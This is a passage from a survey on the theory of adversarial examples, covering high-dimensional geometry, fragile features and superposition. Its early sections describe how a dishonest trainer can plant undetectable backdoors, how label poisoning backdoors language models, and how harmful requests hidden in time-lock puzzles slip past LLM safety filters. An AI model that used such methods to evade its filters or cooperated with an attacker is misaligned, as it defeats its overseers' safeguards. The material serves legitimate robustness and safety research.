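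In another constructed task, the classifier never has to reject an input. Attackers with realistic computing power almost never fool it, but an attacker with unlimited computing power could make its answers meaningless. Certified robustness, by contrast, has to hold even against the unlimited attacker.

These results assume that secure signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because Garg and colleagues proved that any such gap between attackers with limited and unlimited computing power requires problems that are hard on average. The larger obstacle is that the tasks are artificial. Photographs don't normally come with signatures, and a signature can only expose changes made after signing. It is still unknown whether natural image classification has any comparable source of difficulty for attackers.

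### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptography can also help an attacker, particularly one who trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering an input. The company could then charge applicants to tell them what tiny change to the requested amount would guarantee approval.

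Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier. A bank that can only query the model could not feasibly find any input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. For two simpler kinds of model, they proved that the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank can see all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure but secretly chooses the "random" numbers it starts from. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems that some modern encryption also relies on are hard to solve.

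This matters for robustness because every input to a backdoored classifier has an adversarial example. If a perfect robust training method could have such a backdoor, no feasible test could distinguish a truly robust classifier from one that can be fooled near every input. A buyer therefore can't rely on testing alone. Such backdoors don't rule out certified robustness, because a proof of robustness that anyone can check quickly would distinguish a robust network from a backdoored one.

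The possible remedies are limited. The buyer can supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them, but this works only if the buyer also specifies the training method. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the buyer knows roughly how large the triggering changes are, but a trainer who expects the noise can design a backdoor triggered by larger changes.

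Whether defending is harder depends on how much control the attacker has over training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. If the model learns the backdoor's rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models and the defender both learned a simple secret rule, but the attacker and the defender did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one. However, the paper's proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be the hardest thing to obtain.

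### Limits on filters for language models

Language models often come with a filter that uses less computation than the model and is meant to block harmful prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters can't protect some language models. Its main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle, disguised as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't detect that the prompt contains one.

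Ball and colleagues also proved versions of the theorem for filters that may run longer than the model. For prompt filters, these versions assume the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. For filters that check the model's answers, they assume the harm in an answer is hidden in a puzzle the filter can't solve. Another theorem covers filters that can reword prompts, if there is a text watermark that would survive the rewording.

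Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, but they proved something narrower. They showed that no fast filter works for some specially constructed models, which leaves open whether a good filter exists for a particular real model. They acknowledge that the model in their main theorem is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that seemed artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

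The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is more realistic, because developers want filters to use little compute. A capable model may interpret an encoded or indirect request that a small filter can't. System-level defences such as CaMeL avoid this problem because they don't have to recognise which text is harmful.

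## Do high-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Some of the attacker's advantage comes from the number of values in an input. Even a small colour photograph has thousands, and an attacker who changes each one slightly can produce a large total effect. For some artificial kinds of data, researchers have proved that nearly every input must have an adversarial example close by, whatever the classifier. The proofs rest on assumptions that photographs probably don't meet, so they don't show that defence is impossible.

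### The linear explanation

The first explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme non-linearity of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ raises this score fastest by adding $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by

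$$\varepsilon m n.$$

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, every weight is +1 or −1, and the budget is 8/255. The attack then moves the score by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. Random noise of the same size, which raises or lowers each value according to a coin toss, mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by only √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. For an image with $n$ values, the attack therefore moves the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as noise does, which is about 55 times here and about 388 times for a 224×224 colour image.

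Whether 96 is enough depends on how much the score varies between ordinary pictures. If the pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would typically vary by about 14, and the attack would change it by about seven times as much.

Experiments on handwritten digits fit this account. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong when Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. A deeper network trained on images with added random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of one-step adversarial examples, about the same as with ordinary training (89.4%). Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The linear account also helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, because models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a much simpler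 classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction does. This refutes the literal assumption that a network is a single linear function near each image. But neighbouring pieces can slope in much the same direction, and then many small changes to the image still add up.

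A more important limit is that the explanation applies only to networks produced by ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that stays constant around each training image. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

### Concentration of measure

Concentration of measure is a property of high-dimensional spaces, so it holds for any classifier, linear or not. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, each is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A random point therefore lies very close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

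It follows that half of the sphere is within a short distance of almost all the rest. If one widens a half-sphere by a distance $\varepsilon$ along the surface, it covers at least this share of the whole:

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

On an ordinary globe, where $n$ is 3, widening the northern hemisphere by a tenth of the radius raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. When $n$ is 3,072, the same widening makes the hemisphere cover all but about one part in seven million of the surface. By the isoperimetric inequality, any other region covering half of the sphere grows at least as much, whatever its shape.

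Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, applied this to a simple task. The network had to tell whether a random point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran a version of PGD that returned to the same sphere after every step, so the true label could not change. This attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

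This result counts against the theory that adversarial examples must be unlike real data, since every error lay on the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors have to be close for any classifier that makes some. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

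where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the limit only to about 0.21, so a ten-thousandfold improvement in accuracy roughly doubles the robustness. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were all close to this limit.

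The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier. One of the three designs suited the task especially well, and with unlimited training data it learned a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, the same design still passed 20 million random tests, but most of the 500 coefficients that determined its answers were wrong, and it had adversarial examples.

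No such tight limit seems to apply to handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a similar error rate (0.7%) had errors only 1.3 away on average. The network was therefore far less robust than its error rate forced it to be.

### A theorem about any classifier

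Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the assumption that the classifier makes errors. They assumed instead that no class is packed too tightly into one part of the space. Their proof for the sphere has three steps:

- Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. All the other labels together cover at least half.
- Widen that other region by $\varepsilon$. By the isoperimetric inequality, it now covers nearly everything, and only the tiny remainder is safe from attack.
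- Multiply the size of the remainder by the highest density of the class, measured relative to an even spread. The result is the largest share of the class that can be safe.

Images fit better in a cube, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. For a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, Shafahi and colleagues proved that the share of a class that the classifier either gets wrong already or can be made to get wrong is at least

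$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U_c$ is the highest density of the class. If the class spreads evenly over the cube, $U_c$ is 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, and the fraction multiplying $U_c$ is then about 5 in 10 billion. For an evenly spread class, nearly every image is vulnerable.

But the density rises very quickly once the data have any structure. If just 31 of the 3,072 values always stay in one half of their range and the rest vary freely, the density is $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion. The formula then gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Real photographs are far more constrained, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

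The result is even weaker for the per-pixel budgets that most tests use. At 8/255, the formula gives a negative value for every possible class, even an evenly spread one. Shafahi and colleagues think this reflects the shape of the cube, not a flaw in their proof, and a simple example supports them. A classifier that checks only whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5 is vulnerable only when that pixel is within 8/255 of 0.5. In an evenly filled cube, that is about 6% of inputs, however many other pixels there are. A tighter version of the theorem can give a useful guarantee when a class occupies a very small part of the cube, and at least one of ImageNet's thousand classes must be that small.

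Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of pixels matters by itself. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible robustness stays the same relative to the image's Euclidean length, because doubling the width doubles both that length and the length of the change needed to fool every classifier. Classifiers with ordinary training still became easier to fool as the images grew, so this weakness came from the training.

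With adversarial training, robustness grew with image width, as the theory predicted. Yet digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels remained much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to photographs being more varied and complex. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

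### How many directions can an attacker use?

An image usually has several independent directions of attack, so a defence that blocks one may achieve little. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for directions at right angles to one another, each of which could fool the network by itself. Suppose that the loss is roughly linear near the image, and that an attacker needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the rise in loss that a full step along the gradient would give. The largest possible number of such directions is

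$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\, d\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. The reason is essentially Pythagoras' theorem. Each direction has to capture at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's length, and the squares of those fractions can't add up to more than 1. An attacker with five times the necessary strength has $\alpha = 1/5$, and so 25 directions. If a defence blocks one of them and changes nothing else, the attacker can combine the other 24 and keep √(24/25), or 98%, of the original strength.

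Tramèr and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits. They built attacks on one network and tried them on a second, and also tested random mixtures of the directions they found.

| Type of network | Directions found | Directions that transferred | Mixtures that fooled the first network | Mixtures that fooled the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44 | 25 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15 | 2 | 80% | 63% |

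The attacker's budget was large, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 18% of the brightness range. The formula implies that halving the budget would cut the number of directions to about a quarter. The large difference between the two rows shows that the count depends heavily on the network, so the geometry of the input space can't be the whole explanation.

The same experiments help explain why attacks transfer to defended models. On average, an attacker had to move a digit by 1.64 to cross the first network's boundary between classes, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or further away. An early form of adversarial training increased this gap to 0.63, still small compared with the budget of 5. But Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of the digits on which attacks did not transfer between two types of model, so a vulnerable model isn't necessarily vulnerable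 to attacks built on other models.

### Real images fill very little of the space

Nearly every point in the cube of possible images looks like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of it, and the theorems about evenly spread data may therefore say little about them. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, made this argument precise. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of it lies in a set $S$ whose volume satisfies

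$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $C$. This is a property of the data, and is almost the reverse of concentration of measure, which has its strongest effect when data spread evenly.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this sense. An input is safe only if it lies at least $\varepsilon$ inside the region that gets the right label. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its edge, so nearly all the data must fit into the small core that remains. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves $0.99^{3072}$ of its volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion.

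Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could concentrate in the same small set. Pal and colleagues showed that one does exist if each class has its own small set and these sets are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, except for a small overlap. The classifier assigns each set's label to every point within $\varepsilon$ of that set.

One of their examples uses the same sphere as the impossibility theorem. The first class lies in a small cap and its points crowd towards the centre, while the second spreads evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density at the centre of the cap is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A flat cut between the classes is robust to small enough changes for most points. Concentration of measure even helps the defender, because it puts nearly all the second class close to the equator, far from the cap.

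Shafahi and colleagues had anticipated the objection that images lie on a thin surface inside the cube. They suggested adding a little noise to every pixel, which thickens the surface and makes the density finite. Their theorem then applies in principle, but the density can still be far too high for its guarantee to be meaningful.

Neither side has measured the true distribution of photographs. Pal and colleagues proved that robust classifiers exist for certain distributions but gave no general method for finding one, so their result is compatible with the argument that robust training is computationally hard. They did build a certified classifier for data near a few flat surfaces and tested it mainly on handwritten digits, but they acknowledged that real data may not have this structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere theorem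 as a warning about geometry and probably not a full explanation of practical adversarial examples.

Networks may also fail to use the structure of photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". They found that these sets have far more dimensions than the set of images people would call cats, even for the most robust networks. Since volume grows exponentially with dimension, a network classifies an enormous number of inputs as cats that look like noise to a person. Images of real cats can therefore be tightly concentrated while the inputs the network classifies as cats are spread almost everywhere. This is a problem with what networks learn, and a rival explanation is that they learn features that are useful but easy to disturb.

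### Are people an example of a robust classifier?

Pal and colleagues cite human vision as evidence that robust classification is possible. People cope well with the perturbations that defeat networks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which people detected changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time, but a person can notice a faint pattern on a picture of a dog without mistaking the dog for a car.

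Adversarial perturbations can still cause people to make more mistakes when they see an image only briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring in the human eye. They showed the perturbed images to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were large, at 32 levels out of 255. People made more errors on these images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, which suggests that the perturbation's pattern contributed to the errors, in addition to any loss of image quality.

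In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to make a network label it a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance. When people had unlimited time, however, the perturbations generally didn't change their answer.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found an effect with much smaller changes and no time limit. They showed people two versions of the same picture, altered by 2 to 16 levels, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants chose the version that networks scored higher for that category roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The bias grew with the size of the change. This is good evidence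 that people and networks share some sensitivity to these patterns, but choosing between two nearly identical pictures is much easier to influence than recognising an object.

Earlier work had found less agreement. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's choices matched those of networks only weakly, and close to chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as colour and the choice of possible answers. It mostly concerns other kinds of adversarial image, so it doesn't refute the later result, but it shows how much the answer depends on the design of the experiment. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a much stricter test, which none of these experiments comes close to meeting. A small change to any picture, such as one of bananas, would have to make a person see any object the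 attacker chooses, such as a crocodile.

However, nobody has tested human vision with white-box attacks, because an attacker can't compute a brain's gradients. All these perturbations are therefore transfer attacks, which can make even a weak defence look strong. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time might be highly vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Certified classifiers are firmer evidence that robustness is possible. The one described earlier, with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, is far from good enough for most uses, but it proves that a substantial share of real images can be safe from every attack of that size.

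## Do attacks exploit the features that networks learn?

High-dimensional geometry can't fully explain adversarial examples, because reasonably robust classifiers of photographs exist. Another possible explanation is that attacks alter patterns that help to identify an image but that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label. That pattern could be a dog's ears or a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs. If a tiny change can reverse the texture, the network misclassifies the picture, though a person wouldn't notice the change.

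### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if this stays true when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

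$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but becomes misleading under attack. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and a permitted change to the input can move the feature's value by 0.5. An attacker can lower the correlation to −0.2, so that on average the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because its loss depends only on how well they predict the label.

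The definition is rather loose. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the real data and differs only on other inputs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition doesn't quite capture their idea, so the case for the idea rests on their experiments.

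### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then altered every training image until the network gave it a chosen wrong label, and stored the altered image with that label. They limited each alteration to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, so the pictures looked the same. They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

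They assigned wrong labels in two ways. In the random-label set, each image got a label chosen at random. In the shifted-label set, each image got the label of the next class on the list, so every picture of a cat was labelled "deer". They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal images, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on normal images, nine-class ImageNet |
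|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The shifted-label result is the lower of the two but more convincing, because everything visible in that training set points to the wrong answer. Cats were labelled as deer, for example, so a network that recognised cats by shape would call the cats in the test set deer. The CIFAR-10 network's answers matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the invisible changes than on the visible animals.

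The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to create the perturbations. The new network then matched 5.8% of the true labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones. Perturbations this small have little effect on a robust network, so they contained little for the new network to learn.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as the training image did. Any feature that this network did not use should then be uncorrelated with the label. They trained new networks on the altered pictures, without attacks during training.

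| Training on CIFAR-10 | Normal accuracy | Robust accuracy (Euclidean budget 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, substitutes from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary, substitutes from a non-robust network | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |

Changing only the data was therefore enough for ordinary training to produce a fairly robust network. This is good evidence that the data matter, but the network had only part of the robustness of the one used to make the substitute data.

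### Leakage, distillation and mere errors

Several researchers published replies in the journal Distill in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an image altered towards "dog" may also become slightly more like a dog in ordinary ways, and that nothing in the random-label set contradicts this faint clue. He trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. With the random-label set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images, so robust features explain at least some of that result. With the shifted-label set, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there.

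Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even if the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, scored 49.7% on the normal test set. In another experiment, he took a network trained on handwritten digits and gave it photographs of clothes, which it labelled as digits (a dress as an "8", for instance). A second network trained only on the clothes and these labels classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

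Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is an indirect form of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely agreed. They argued that copying a network's features yields an accurate new network only if those features are useful for normal images, which was their original claim.

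Nakkiran's reply limited the claim more. He built adversarial examples that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the right answer. These examples should therefore not rely on features that the networks share. With perturbations of at most 8/255, his attack succeeded on the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD (99.6%). But PGD's examples also produced the chosen label on a newly trained network 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Nakkiran's.

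He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples. The new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. These adversarial examples are errors specific to one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls them "adversarial bugs".

Nakkiran also showed that such errors can arise where the data have no fragile features. His images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and he gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9. He trained a deep network until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 then made it fail on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data,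 so memorising the wrong labels had caused the weakness.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples exploit useful features. They argued that fixing a network's errors won't stop every attack, because some would still work on a network that had learned from its data without mistakes. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this argument.

Ilyas and colleagues also argued that networks can prefer fragile features to visible ones, but this is less certain. When Nakkiran ran the shifted-label experiment with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the new network matched 23.7% of the true labels and 40.4% of the shifted ones, so it had relied more on visible features. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite using a different kind of perturbation budget. Fragile features are clearly useful, but how strongly a network prefers them seems to depend on the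 set-up.

### The price of giving up fragile features

A network that stops using useful features should lose accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a simple case. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

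Let $p$ be 0.9, $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.02. One weak feature has the right sign only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. That mean is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses the average is right 97.7% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04. Shifting each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class moves their average to two standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The attacker can't flip the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a change of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 90% accurate with or without this attack.

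| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Strong feature only | 90% | 90% |

A cleverer combination of the features can't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a normal accuracy of $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. With $p = 0.9$ the limit is $9\delta$, so a classifier with 97.7% normal accuracy can't have more than about 20% robust accuracy, and one with 95% can't have more than 45%.

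The limit exists because the attack makes an input's weak features look exactly like those of the other class. After the attack, a positive input with a correct strong feature is indistinguishable from a normal negative input whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier has to treat the two alike. The strong and weak features conflict in about 90% of attacked inputs but only about 10% of normal ones. A classifier can therefore gain at most nine points of robust accuracy for each point of normal accuracy it gives up.

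Adversarially trained networks show a similar loss in practice. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training reduced normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve normal accuracy when training images are scarce, particularly on handwritten digits, but reduces it once there are enough images. In their model, even unlimited data would not remove the trade-off.

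Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but lie close enough to a class boundary for an attacker to push across. In the example above, the average of the weak features has a natural error of 2.3% and a boundary error of 95.4%. The strong feature has a natural error of 10% and no boundary error. Defenders can choose how much of one kind of error to accept to reduce the other.

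Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for photographs. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that it isn't inherent in the standard image datasets, because pictures from different classes lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They blamed the loss of accuracy on current training methods. No such classifier can exist in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because they assumed that the only robust feature is sometimes wrong.

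Ilyas and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the perfect one. So fragile features don't necessarily force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But even if such a classifier exists for photographs, training on a limited number of them may not find it. Tsipras and colleagues add that people, the usual example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust, do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the fragile features. Current methods do lose accuracy, but the theorem doesn't show that this loss must persist.

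### Superposition

A rival explanation is that attacks work because of the way networks store features. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and many researchers think a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm on normal images because few features are active at once.

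If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ is its strength in an image, the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. When the network measures feature $j$, it gets

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Suppose 200 features each overlap by 0.05 with the direction for "cat", and an attacker raises the strength of each by 0.1. Each one adds only 0.005, but together they add 1, as much as a cat feature with a strength of 1. The changes may look like noise because the 200 features don't have to be related to cats.

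Elhage and colleagues proposed this link in 2022 and demonstrated it in very small networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended those experiments. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when they are rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks stored. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

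Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. This should be less accurate when many features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones. Images altered with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage of the network as normal images.

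The theory of non-robust features seems to offer another explanation for the better reconstruction, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none besides their own. If adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, the autoencoder has fewer features to rebuild, whatever made the network vulnerable. The experiment shows that robustness affects superposition, but the account needs evidence that superposition affects robustness.

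In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the number of hidden dimensions a small network had per class. In their artificial task, each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to choose the class with the most. With as many hidden dimensions as classes, the network had no need for superposition, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Adding classes without adding dimensions lowered robust accuracy.

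PGD's perturbations also closely matched the best ones calculated from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. The match is not very impressive, because the network was linear and the calculated perturbation is therefore the gradient of one class's lead over another, which PGD roughly follows anyway.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on ordinary images, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between the class directions in that layer to predict how an attack from one class to another, such as truck to car, would affect the scores of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10. They produced a similar effect without a narrow layer by increasing weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's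 weights small. The effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations measure the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. The low figure of 0.16 suggests that overlap between class directions explains little in a CIFAR-10 network with enough room. Such networks are still easy to fool. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, but the main experiments didn't examine them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is the only cause.

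### What each account predicts

The two accounts agree on many points but differ on what should make an attack easier or harder. Some entries below are inferences from the theories, not claims their proponents have tested.

| | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Attacks transfer between networks that learn the same fragile features | Attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features in the same way |
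| Compressed networks | More vulnerable only if compression makes them rely more on fragile features | More vulnerable, because less room means more interference |
| Adversarial training | Removes fragile features, so accuracy falls even in a very large network | Reduces overlap, so a larger network should lose less accuracy |

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers accuracy. Gorton and Lewis attribute the loss to capacity, since a network with less superposition stores fewer features. If that is the whole reason, adding dimensions should restore the accuracy. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, extra dimensions wouldn't help, because the useful information is itself fragile. A fair test would have to separate the effect of network size from that of the amount of training data, because robust networks also seem to need more data.

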